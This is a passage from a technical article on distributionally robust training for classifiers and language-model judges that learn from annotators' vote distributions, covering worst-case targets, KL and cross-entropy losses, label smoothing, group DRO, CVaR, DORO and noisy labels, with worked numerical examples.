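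Smoothing the centre often solves the problem. With add-one smoothing, five unanimous votes give the centre (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). For the same overconfident model, the first step moves 0.09 from the leading label to the other two, and the target reaches the edge of the ball on the third step. A label gains probability in a step only when its log ratio, log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is above the average for all the labels. Smoothing therefore lets an unseen label gain probability only when the model gives it too little. Lyu and colleagues smooth some of the targets for their method toward the average label shares in the training data. This also avoids zeros for any label that occurs in that data, without pulling items toward an even split.

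The search also stalls when the model fits the votes well. If the model predicts exactly (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for the committee item, every log ratio is zero and the target doesn't move, although the ball contains targets with a KL divergence of 0.241. The divergence is at its minimum at the starting point, so the gradient there gives no direction. Even with a slightly different prediction of (0.61, 0.20, 0.19), five steps move the target by only 0.019. The adversary therefore weakens as the model's predictions approach the votes, and nothing pushes a model that matches the votes away from them, just as in ordinary training on the full distribution. The cross-entropy adversary, by contrast, moves the target by the full radius even when the model matches the votes.

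When the model's prediction doesn't match the votes, the search pushes the target further from the prediction. This may do little more than enlarge the training step, which depends on the difference between the target and the prediction. For the committee item, with the votes as the target and a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), that difference is (−0.10, 0, +0.10). After five steps of ascent, it is (−0.20, −0.08, +0.29), which is 2.6 times as long and points in nearly the same direction, about 16 degrees away.

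The adversary increases the gradients more for items the model predicts badly than for items it predicts well, and within an item it increases them most for labels with a low predicted probability. This unevenness matters because Chen and colleagues use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so would largely cancel a uniform increase. The adversary could therefore improve a model by directing more of the training toward the model's mistakes, without making it robust to other plausible targets. A fair test would train a second model on the votes and enlarge the difference between each item's votes and the model's prediction by the same factor as the adversary does, but keep the difference's original direction. If the second model did equally well, the search for a worst-case target would have added nothing beyond this reweighting.

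### The cost of projection

Chen and colleagues run a general-purpose convex solver, CVXPY, once for every projection. With five projection steps per item in each pass, training on 8,000 inference items for two passes requires 80,000 projections. If each one took five milliseconds, the total would be about seven minutes. That would be noticeable but hardly prohibitive, given that Lyu and colleagues' re-implementation took 111 minutes to train on 17,986 inference items.

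General solvers slow training by a larger factor when the rest of the calculation takes little computation. Kumar and colleagues compared their formula with a linear-programming solver on randomly generated problems, using a set that limits the total absolute change in the probabilities. Updates took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long with the formula as updates in ordinary training, and 77 to 5,343 times as long with the solver.

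A developer can avoid the solver in label training too. A program can find the nearest valid distribution by subtracting the same number from every entry and setting any negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the entries sum to one. *Projection onto the probability simplex* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2013) gives a short proof that a simple algorithm for this is correct. Sorting the entries is the slowest step, and it takes almost no time with three or five labels.

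The limit on distance requires one more calculation. *Robust Accelerated Primal-Dual Methods for Computing Saddle Points* (2021) describes an efficient method for a ball centred on the even split. It first finds the nearest valid distribution and stops if that point is already inside the ball. A similar method works for a ball centred on the votes. If the nearest valid distribution is outside the ball, the program moves the original point straight toward the votes until the valid distribution nearest to it lies on the edge of the ball. This finds the exact projection by searching only for how far to move the point.

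In many cases even that is unnecessary. For example, a sixth step on the committee item would take the target to (0.471, 0.081, 0.448), which is 0.304 from the votes. Shrinking the change from the votes to a length of 0.25 gives (0.494, 0.102, 0.404). None of these probabilities is negative, so this is already the exact projection.

### Random starts and other remedies

Adversarial training on images often starts the search at a random point in the allowed set, as Wang and Zhang do. Chen and colleagues always start from the votes. A random start would help with all three ways their search gets stuck. It gives unseen labels some probability, and it moves the target away from the minimum of the loss when the model matches the votes. Several random starts can also lead to different peaks, and the program can keep the worst target it finds.

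Five steps may still be too few. Suppose the model predicts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which matches the committee's votes, and the search starts from (0.55, 0.20, 0.25). Five steps raise the KL divergence from 0.008 to 0.036, far below the ball's maximum of 0.241. The steps are short because Chen and colleagues multiply the gradient by a constant, so a small gradient produces a small step. The image attack that Wang and Zhang describe uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, which keeps the steps large even where the gradient is small. For labels, a developer could rescale every step to a length of 0.05. From this starting point, four such steps in a straight line away from the votes would reach the edge of the ball.

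With few labels, a developer can also search the edge of the set without using the gradient, because a convex function always reaches its maximum somewhere on the edge. For a preference between two replies, the edge is two points. For three labels, it is a circle, cut off wherever a probability would become negative, and checking a few hundred evenly spaced points plus the corners would closely approximate the worst target. Five ratings leave too many directions for a fine grid, so a gradient search from random starting points is more practical.

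A more accurate search does not necessarily train a better model. Wang and Zhang trained one image classifier against an attack with seven small steps and another against an attack with two large steps. Against a much stronger attack of 100 steps, the classifiers scored 47.2% and 46.2% respectively. Their adversary changed pixels and could always find a direction to move in, so the result is little evidence about a search that returns the votes unchanged. It does suggest that getting the search to move at all matters more than finding the exact maximum.

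## What worst-case training makes the model predict

Training against the worst-case target can make a model either less or more confident than the annotators, depending on the loss. On the committee item, 60% of the votes are for entailment. With a radius of 0.25, the best prediction under worst-case cross-entropy gives entailment 40%, and the best one under worst-case KL divergence gives it 66%. Both figures assume that the model can choose each item's prediction freely and that the search always finds the exact worst target. Real training satisfies neither assumption, but the figures show the direction in which each loss moves predictions.

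### Cross-entropy favors the most even split

Suppose eight of ten people prefer reply A to reply B, and the developer considers any share for A from 0.7 to 0.9 plausible. The prediction that minimizes the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.7, the plausible share closest to an even split.

In general, if the set of targets includes its boundary and every mixture of its members, the best prediction is the member with the highest entropy. Euclidean balls meet both conditions. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) explains this rule and traces it to work by Topsøe in 1979.

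Predicting p*, the member of the set with the highest entropy, gives the lowest worst-case loss. The adversary can always choose p* as the target, and every prediction then has a loss of at least H(p*), the entropy of p*. Predicting p* also keeps the loss from exceeding H(p*) for any other target. As the target moves from p* toward another member p, its entropy initially changes at the rate CE(p, p*) − H(p*), where CE(p, p*) is the loss from predicting p* when the target is p. This rate can't be positive because p* has the highest entropy in the set, so CE(p, p*) is at most H(p*).

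The second condition matters because, if the only plausible shares were 0.2 and 0.8, both would have the same entropy, but predicting either one would risk a loss of 1.33. Predicting 0.5 would limit the loss to 0.69.

The table shows both losses at the two ends of the range from 0.7 to 0.9.

| Predicted share for A | Cross-entropy if the target is 0.7 | Cross-entropy if the target is 0.9 | KL divergence if the target is 0.7 | KL divergence if the target is 0.9 |
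|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.611 | 0.441 | 0 | 0.116 |
| 0.800 | 0.639 | 0.362 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| 0.807 | 0.643 | 0.358 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.900 | 0.765 | 0.325 | 0.154 | 0 |

In every row, cross-entropy is higher when the target is 0.7, so the upper end of the range doesn't affect the best prediction. The best prediction would still be 0.7 if the range extended to 1.0. If the range included 0.5, the best prediction would be 0.5, even if most of the range favored A.

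### KL divergence favors the centre of the set

Under KL divergence, the best worst-case prediction minimises the largest divergence from any member of the set. For the range from 0.7 to 0.9, this prediction is 0.807, where the divergence from both ends is equal. It is slightly above the midpoint of 0.8 because a given difference in probability produces a larger divergence near certainty.

Haussler proved a general version in *A General Minimax Result for Relative Entropy* (1996). An adversary picks a distribution from a set, and a statistician makes a prediction without knowing which one was picked. The statistician's loss is the KL divergence from the picked distribution to the prediction. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is always a mixture of distributions in the set, or a limit of such mixtures. Gallager, and later Davisson and Leon-Garcia, had already proved this for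 finite sets of outcomes, which is enough for labels. Information theorists call the result the redundancy-capacity theorem. Grünwald and Dawid add that when the adversary has a best mixture, it uses only distributions whose divergence from the prediction equals the maximum. In this example, the mixture puts 47% of its weight on 0.7 and 53% on 0.9.

Both ends of the range now matter. Extending it to 1.0 would raise the best prediction from 0.81 to 0.88.

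With three labels, the KL centre can be more confident than the votes. For the committee item and a radius of 0.25, a direct calculation puts the centre at (0.66, 0.17, 0.17). The two hardest targets are (0.66, 0.34, 0) and (0.66, 0, 0.34). In each, everyone who rejects entailment agrees on one alternative, so a model that splits its remaining probability between neutral and contradiction does badly. The best worst-case prediction is the average of these two targets. It gives entailment a higher probability than the votes do because both targets do, not because there is more evidence that people would choose entailment.

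Suppose an item has one vote, for A, and the developer lets up to 20% of the probability move to B. Training with worst-case cross-entropy makes the model predict A with probability 0.80, while worst-case KL divergence makes it predict 0.92. A developer could also use label relaxation, which trains against the target in the set that gives the lowest loss, so every prediction from 0.80 to 1 has zero loss.

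Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, considered both worst-case losses for sets like this one. They chose cross-entropy because worst-case KL divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for a wrong label approaches zero. So does worst-case cross-entropy, though, so this is a weak reason to prefer it. Their formula for worst-case KL divergence also assumes the adversary always moves as much probability as the set allows. But if a model gives A only 0.6, the worst target is the original label, with a divergence of 0.51, compared with 0.09 when 20% of the probability moves to B.

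KL divergence is the more sensible choice for a judge that is supposed to reproduce how people split. Grünwald and Dawid note that the loss in excess of the best achievable, which here is KL divergence, is often the natural one for statistical problems. Cross-entropy is high for an evenly divided population even when the model predicts the split perfectly. Cross-entropy is still reasonable if the developer wants the judge to hedge whenever the votes leave room for doubt.

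### Worst-case cross-entropy as a penalty on logits

A classifier first produces a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss on label i, −log qᵢ, is therefore −zᵢ plus a number that is the same for every label. Subtracting the average loss removes that number and leaves −(zᵢ − z̄), where z̄ is the average logit. The worst-case target in a Euclidean ball raises the cross-entropy by the radius times the length of the centred losses, so for votes c and radius r:

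worst-case CE = CE(c, q) + r √(Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²)

A developer can therefore train on the votes with an extra penalty on the spread of the logits, without computing a worst-case target. The formula is exact as long as the worst-case target has no negative probabilities.

For the two replies, the radius is 0.141 and the penalty is 0.1 times the difference between the logits. When the model favors A, the gradient is the prediction minus 0.8, plus a constant 0.1 from the penalty. The gradient is zero at a prediction of 0.7, so training stops there, which matches the maximum-entropy answer.

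The penalty's gradient has length r however confident the model is, unless all the logits are already equal. If the votes are within r of an even split, the penalty is strong enough to make all the logits equal. A penalty on the squared length could never completely remove the model's preference for a label, because its gradient shrinks with the logits.

Goibert and Dohmatob derived the closest published equivalent. They use a total-variation set and assume each item has one correct label. Their penalty is the share of probability that the adversary may move, times the gap between the correct label's logit and the lowest logit. They also show that standard label smoothing penalizes the gap between the correct label's logit and the average of the others. The Euclidean penalty is between the two, because it acts on every label but in proportion to how far that label's logit is from the average.

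### Label smoothing and confidence penalties

Worst-case cross-entropy and label smoothing both make predictions flatter, but they treat items with different votes differently. Hanselle and colleagues describe label smoothing as training with a set that contains only a moved centre. The version they use moves each target a fixed fraction of the way to the even split, while a Euclidean adversary moves it a fixed distance.

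With two labels, worst-case training with a radius of 0.141 and smoothing by one third both turn a vote share of 0.80 into a prediction of 0.70. A share of 0.95 becomes 0.85 under worst-case training and 0.80 under smoothing. A share of 0.55 becomes 0.50 under worst-case training but 0.53 under smoothing, which preserves the majority. With a fixed radius, worst-case training therefore removes the distinction between narrow majorities and ties, while smoothing only weakens it. This could be appropriate for five votes, but for a hundred it would discard useful information.

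A confidence penalty rewards the model for higher-entropy predictions without changing the target. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested it on large networks, reasoning that very confident predictions are often a symptom of overfitting. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, explain that label smoothing adds KL(u ‖ q), the KL divergence from the even split u to the prediction q, while the confidence penalty adds the same divergence in the other direction, KL(q ‖ u). The next table compares these terms with the length of the centred logits for two labels, before any weighting.

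| Model's probability for A | Length of the centred logits | Label smoothing term | Confidence penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.287 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 1.554 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 3.249 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 0.9999 | 6.513 | 3.912 | 0.692 |

The first two terms keep growing as the model approaches certainty, while the confidence penalty levels off at 0.693. Smoothing and worst-case cross-entropy therefore both keep a model from giving any label zero probability. Meister and colleagues consider this a disadvantage in text generation, where a model should be able to rule out some words. This matters less for a judge with three or five labels, since a few annotators can rarely show that nobody would choose a given label.

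Near an even split, both KL terms have gradients close to zero, so they have little effect on a model with a slight preference. Only the logit penalty's gradient keeps its full size there.

Experiments suggest that the strength of such a penalty matters more than its form. Pereyra and colleagues found that label smoothing did better than the confidence penalty on one speech recognition benchmark, with an error rate of 21.6% compared with 22.0%, but did worse on a language modelling benchmark. On a German-to-English translation task, Meister and colleagues measured a score of 35.7 without regularization, 36.9 with label smoothing at its usual strength, 37.2 with label smoothing at a tuned strength, and 37.5 with a tuned confidence penalty. They conclude that label smoothing is not special, because other penalties in the same family do about as well once tuned.

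Translation is a different task from predicting people's disagreement, so these scores don't show which method would work best for a judge. A developer who reports a gain from worst-case cross-entropy should still compare it with tuned label smoothing, since both methods flatten predictions and smoothing is simpler.

### What the majority-label term adds

Chen and colleagues combine KL divergence with cross-entropy against the majority label, r, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 in their robustness tests. They added the cross-entropy term to stabilize training and compare it to knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from both a larger model's probabilities and the correct labels.

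Once the adversary has chosen a target p′, the two terms combine into one cross-entropy plus a constant:

0.8 KL(p′ ‖ q) + 0.2 CE(r, q) = CE(0.8p′ + 0.2r, q) + constant

The effective target is therefore 80% of the perturbed distribution plus 20% of the majority label. Without an adversary, the committee item's target becomes (0.68, 0.16, 0.16), which is sharper than the votes. The leading label gains a fifth of the other labels' probability, so divided items change the most and unanimous items don't change at all. In a tie, the target favors whichever label the program picks as the majority. If five people split 2, 2 and 1 and the program picks the first label, the effective target is (0.52, 0.32, 0.16).

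The adversary complicates the effect because its target changes with the prediction. For the two replies, the mixed loss without an adversary gives A a probability of 0.84, up from 0.80 in the votes. With an exact adversary, the best prediction is 0.807, the same as under KL divergence alone. If the model predicts more than 0.807, the worst target becomes 0.7, and adding the majority label gives an effective target of 0.76, which pulls the prediction down. If the model predicts less than 0.807, the worst target is 0.9, and the effective target of 0.92 pulls the prediction up. In this example, the majority label would need a weight above 0.36 to change the best prediction.

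On the committee item, the majority label does change the answer. The table lists the probability of entailment that each objective leads to, calculated for a model that can predict any distribution over the labels. The other labels share the remaining probability equally. The five-step search uses Chen and colleagues' published settings.

| Training objective | Probability of entailment |
|---|---|
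| The votes, without an adversary | 0.60 |
| Cross-entropy, exact worst target | 0.40 |
| KL divergence, exact worst target | 0.66 |
| KL divergence, five-step search | 0.60 |
| Mixed loss, without an adversary | 0.68 |
| Mixed loss, exact worst target | 0.73 |
| Mixed loss, five-step search | 0.65 |

The five-step search leads to different predictions from the exact one. Under KL divergence alone, the model's prediction converges to the votes, because the search doesn't move the target once the prediction matches them. Under the mixed loss, the majority label pushes the prediction above the votes, and the search partly offsets this by moving the target in the opposite direction, to about 0.56 for entailment.

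So on this item, the adversary brings the model closer to the votes than the mixed loss alone would. This could lower a model's measured KL divergence from human votes without protecting it against other plausible targets. A developer could check for this by training without an adversary and giving the majority label less weight. For the committee item, a weight of about 0.11 would also lead the model to predict 0.65.

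### Where the one-item theory stops applying

A language model uses the same parameters for every item, so training can't set each prediction independently. Suppose a model can't distinguish two preference items and must give both the same prediction. The vote shares for A are 0.80 and 0.45, and the adversary can move each by up to 0.1. If the model could predict each item separately, the best worst-case predictions under cross-entropy would be 0.70 and 0.50, which average 0.60. But the best shared prediction is 0.525, because the adversary's worst targets for any shared prediction above 0.5 are 0.70 and 0.35, and training moves the model to their average.

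Ordinary training on the votes would give a shared prediction of 0.625, so worst-case training flattens the prediction by 0.1. The first item alone would justify that change, but the second would justify a change of only 0.05 in the opposite direction. A model with limited capacity makes many such compromises, and the one-item theorems can't predict their results.

Stopping early can also hide the difference between the two losses. In the example with plausible shares from 0.7 to 0.9, both losses have the same worst target, 0.7, whenever the model gives A a probability above 0.807, so they train the model identically in that range. If a model starts at 0.99 and training ends when it reaches 0.85, the choice of loss makes no difference. Chen and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident before this kind of training, and they train theirs for only two passes through the data.

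The adversary also makes the training steps larger while the model is overconfident. A model trained against it could therefore be closer to the votes after a short run just because it has moved further.

Results for simple models may not apply to language models either. Hanselle and colleagues studied Mixup, which trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples. They proved that Mixup has no effect on the solution for a linear model with squared loss. They also found datasets on which Mixup changes the solution when the loss is cross-entropy or when the model isn't linear in its input.

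## Sets of distributions over a whole dataset

The methods so far give each item its own set of target distributions and keep the mix of items fixed. Most research on DRO instead uses a set of distributions around that of the whole dataset, where each example is an item with its label or a pair of replies with a preference. The adversary can then make some kinds of example more common than they were in the training data. Training against this adversary would protect a judge that was trained mostly on good summaries and then used mostly on poor ones.

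### Reweighting toward high loss

Suppose the set contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the training data is at most ρ. The worst distribution in it gives example i, with loss ℓᵢ, the weight

wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ depends on the radius, and a larger radius means a lower temperature and more uneven weights. A developer can find the worst-case loss without searching over the weights. A duality theorem in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues turns that search into a minimization over the temperature alone:

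worst-case loss = minimum over τ > 0 of [ τρ + τ log( average of exp(ℓᵢ/τ) ) ]

Another common choice, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average loss on the worst fraction α of the data. Its set contains every distribution that gives no example more than 1/α times its ordinary weight, and its dual is also a search over one number:

CVaR = minimum over η of [ η + (average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0)) / α ]

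The best η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. The table applies both sets to four examples with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.0.

| Loss on the example | Ordinary weight | KL, radius 0.05 (τ = 4) | KL, radius 0.75 (τ = 1) | CVaR, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 21% | 6% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 25% | 40% | 83% | 50% |
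| Weighted loss | 0.98 | 1.37 | 2.55 | 1.70 |

CVaR limits the average loss even on groups that nobody has identified. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the population, its average loss can't exceed the average loss on the fraction α with the highest losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this in *DORO*, along with a looser bound for chi-square sets.

Neither of these sets can include an example that isn't in the training data, just as a KL set around the raw votes excludes unseen labels. Chen and Paschalidis point out that this may limit how well the model generalizes.

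### Named groups

When a developer knows which groups matter, the set can be much smaller. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divide the training data into named groups and minimize the average loss on the worst one. In the MultiNLI inference dataset, negation words such as "never" appear unusually often in contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made six groups by splitting each of the three labels into examples with and without a negation word. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

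After each batch, the method multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of the step size times the group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model on the weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on MultiNLI and two image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with hair color as the label and gender as the misleading cue. Waterbirds places pictures of birds on backgrounds of land or water. The table shows accuracy on the worst test group.

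| Dataset and training | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, to convergence | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| CelebA, to convergence | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Waterbirds, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

On MultiNLI and CelebA, group DRO gained almost nothing when the network trained to convergence. By then the network fitted nearly every training example, so even the worst group had almost no training loss to reduce. Stopping early preserved the differences between groups but lowered average accuracy by one to three points. Early stopping also hurt ordinary training on the image datasets, so a fairer comparison is with the better of the two ordinary models, one stopped early and one trained to convergence. The gains are then still large, at 12 points on MultiNLI,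 47 on CelebA and 26 on Waterbirds.

### Moving inputs and flipping labels

A Wasserstein set allows examples that aren't in the training data. The developer sets a price for turning one example into another, for instance the distance between the two inputs plus a fixed price κ if the label changes. The earlier robust classifiers that Chen and Paschalidis describe had separate limits for changes to inputs and labels, but here both draw on a single budget, the radius r. Kuhn and colleagues prove a dual that holds for any such price:

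worst-case loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [ λr + average over examples of the maximum over (x′, y′) of ( ℓ(x′, y′) − λ × price ) ]

For each training example, the adversary chooses the altered input x′ and label y′ that maximize the loss minus λ times the penalty for the change. If κ is very high, the adversary only moves inputs, as in classical adversarial training. If the penalty for moving inputs is very high, it only flips labels.

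If the four earlier examples have two possible labels, the inputs can't move, κ is 1 and the radius is 0.1, the adversary can flip the labels on a tenth of the total weight. On the example with a loss of 0.2, the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.82, and a flip would raise the loss to 1.71. No other flip adds as much, so the adversary makes all its flips there, and the average loss rises from 0.98 to 1.13. It doesn't flip the label on the example with a loss of 3.0, because that would reduce the loss to 0.05. Label flips are therefore concentrated on the model's most confident successes, unlike reweighting, which emphasizes its apparent mistakes.

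For a language-model judge, the hard part is deciding how much each change to the input should count. Replacing "approved" with "rejected" in the committee item is a tiny edit, but it could change the right answer. If it does, a set of distributions that includes the edited item with its old label would train the model to make a mistake.

### Changing the proportions of the classes

In *label shift*, the classes become more or less common but the items within each class stay the same. A camera in a self-driving car may meet far more pedestrians in one city than in another, for example, while pedestrians look much alike in both. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, train a classifier against the worst class proportions within a KL radius of those in the training data. The objective is

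minimize over θ: the maximum over π in the set of Σ π(y) × (average loss on class y)

where π(y) is the adversary's share for class y. The method, ADVSHIFT, alternates between the network and the adversary:

1. Draw a batch and weight each example by the adversary's share for its class divided by the class's share of the training data.
2. Update the network on the weighted loss with an ordinary optimizer.
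3. Estimate the loss on each class from the batch, with a cap of 2.
4. If the adversary's proportions are outside the radius, pull them back by taking the geometric mean of each share and the training share.
5. Multiply each share by the exponential of a step size times the class's loss, and rescale the shares to sum to one.

Steps 4 and 5 replace an exact projection. Zhang and colleagues found that a general solver took more than a minute to project a distribution over 1,000 classes, so 100,000 training steps would have taken more than 100,000 minutes. They also add a small constant to keep the shares away from zero, where the KL divergence makes the updates unstable.

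Zhang and colleagues tested ADVSHIFT on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An ordinary network had an average error of about 24%, but about 80% on some classes. To measure robustness, they found the class proportions within a given KL distance that were worst for each trained model, and calculated its error under them. For large shifts, ADVSHIFT reduced this error by about 8 percentage points on the training data and 2.5 on the validation data, averaged over ten runs. A radius of 0.1 worked best, and larger radii made training unstable. ADVSHIFT also improved on ordinary training on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

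The adversary has to keep updating the class proportions as the model changes. When Zhang and colleagues took the worst proportions for a finished model and trained a new model on those proportions from the start, the results were worse than with ADVSHIFT, and the new model did much worse on the easy classes.

The name "label shift" can mislead in a discussion of annotators, because the method assumes that the relationship between item and label stays the same. That relationship changes if a new group of people labels the same committee item differently. The method would help a judge that is given an unusual proportion of poor summaries, but not one whose users have stricter standards than the original annotators.

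### When the hardest examples have wrong labels

Now suppose the model was right about the example with a loss of 3.0, and the loss is high because the annotator mislabeled it. At a temperature of 1, the KL adversary gives this one example 83% of the total weight, so training mostly goes toward fitting the wrong label. A high loss can mean that an example belongs to a neglected group or that its label is wrong, and a method that uses only losses can't distinguish the two.

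Named groups limit the damage from wrong labels, because all the examples in a group have equal weight. If a tenth of the worst group's labels are wrong, those examples get only a tenth of the total weight, even when the adversary puts all of it on that group. But errors concentrated in one group can still make it the worst group.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between passes. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training became only slightly worse, while both DRO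 methods became much worse and unstable again.

Their remedy, *distributionally and outlier robust optimization* (DORO), discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. If it discards one of the four examples above, the average loss on the worst half of the remaining three is 0.37, compared with 1.70 before. Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, demographic or otherwise.

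| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, although the gain for chi-square on CelebA was much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across passes fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points.

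These results depended on group labels, which the method was meant to do without. Zhai and colleagues used the labels in the validation data to choose which version of each model to keep, and they report that none of the alternatives they tried was satisfactory. They also picked the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy. DORO has one more setting to tune than plain DRO, so some of its advantage may come from the extra tuning.

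The fraction of examples to discard, ε, must be chosen carefully. On CelebA, the best ε was 0.005, and worst-group accuracy fell at larger values. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of that dataset, so discarding 1% could remove the whole group if its examples had the highest losses.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) builds trimming like DORO's into a Bayesian version of DRO. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) shows that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating a mean when some of the data is contaminated. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) optimizes for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst, so high-loss examples get less weight. For a KL set at a temperature of 1, that would give the wrongly labelled example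 about 2% of the weight instead of 83%.

A recent experiment suggests that the conflict is not always so severe. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a group of models that give extra weight to high-loss examples. When 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were replaced with different labels chosen uniformly at random (symmetric noise), the method still beat ordinary training and a version that chose the extra-weighted examples at random. The proposed explanation is that wrongly labelled examples have erratic losses, while examples from small groups have consistently high ones. That may hold for random errors, but annotators who share a misunderstanding would make consistent errors.

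Genuine disagreement creates a different problem. Suppose a developer treats the committee item's five votes as five separate examples, and the model predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). At a temperature of 1, each vote's weight is proportional to one divided by the model's probability for that label. The two minority votes then get 84% of the item's weight, although they are only 40% of the votes. A filter that removes high-loss examples would have the opposite effect, discarding those two votes first and leaving only the majority label. Neither method reproduces the split, because both treat an unlikely label as a property of a single example and not as part of a distribution.

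### Why reweighting may not change the model

Even sensible weights may have little effect on a large network. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies every method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, including those whose weights change during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, means ordinary training.

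The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and weighting the examples changes only the multiples. The parameters can therefore move only within the space that the training inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every example perfectly. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at the same point as ordinary training.

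Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights that balanced the two classes, and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that these methods give nearly the same predictions in very wide neural networks, and that the difference vanishes as the width grows. Regularization doesn't help unless it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse. This agrees with the group DRO results, where early stopping made a large difference.

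The theorem for wide networks assumes that every example's weight settles at a value above zero, so it may not apply to a method that permanently ignores some examples, as DORO would if it discarded the same ones every time. The theorem also describes the model that training eventually reaches, whereas Chen and colleagues' judges stop training after two passes over the data. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) addresses a different question and proves a more favorable result, that well-chosen weights can give a tighter bound on the error in selected regions of the data where the model can be confident.

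The finding shows how reweighting a dataset differs from perturbing an item's target. If a network can match the votes on every item, doing so is optimal under any set of weights, so reweighting doesn't change its best predictions. An adversary that alters the targets can still change the best prediction, as worst-case cross-entropy did for the two replies.

### A set around the estimated true label

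Guo, Yi and Wang (2024), in *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, return to a separate set for each item, but centre it on the posterior, which is the estimated probability of each possible true label given the item and the annotators' labels. They assume that every item has one true label, which annotators sometimes get wrong.

Bayes's theorem combines a classifier's prediction with an estimate of how often the annotators make each kind of mistake. If the classifier gives label A a probability of 0.6, and an annotator who is right 80% of the time also chooses A, the posterior for A is (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 0.86. Both the classifier and the estimated error rates may be wrong, so Guo and colleagues train against the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the posterior.

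With a price c for changing one label into another, the dual of the worst-case loss for an item is

minimum over γ ≥ 0 of [ γε + average over labels y from the posterior of the maximum over y′ of ( ℓ(y′) − γ c(y′, y) ) ]

Finding a separate γ for every item would be slow, so the method uses one value for the whole dataset, which gives an upper bound on the original objective. This limits the *average* distance across items, so the adversary can move more probability on some items than on others. Suppose there are two items with two labels each, and the model matches the posteriors for the more likely label, which are 0.95 and 0.60. If the adversary can move 0.1 of the probability on each item, the average loss rises by 0.17. If it can move 0.1 on average, it moves 0.2 on the first item and none on the second, and the average loss rises by 0.29. The bound is therefore looser, and the adversary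 concentrates on the items where the model is most confident.

Guo and colleagues also solve for the best prediction on a single item. With cross-entropy loss and two labels a distance of 1 apart, a posterior of 0.8 and a radius of 0.1 give a prediction of 0.7, the same maximum-entropy answer as for a set around the votes. For a loss that falls linearly with the probability of the true label, the model should give a label probability 1 if its posterior is at least 0.5 plus the radius, and otherwise give each label 0.5.

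The all-or-nothing answer leads to a rule for assigning pseudo-labels, which the program treats as true. The program divides the highest posterior by the second highest and assigns the most probable label only if the ratio reaches a threshold. In the example above, the ratio is 6. If the annotator had chosen B instead, the posterior for B would be 0.73 and the ratio 2.7. With a threshold of 3, the program would label the item A in the first case and leave it out of the training data for that pass in the second.

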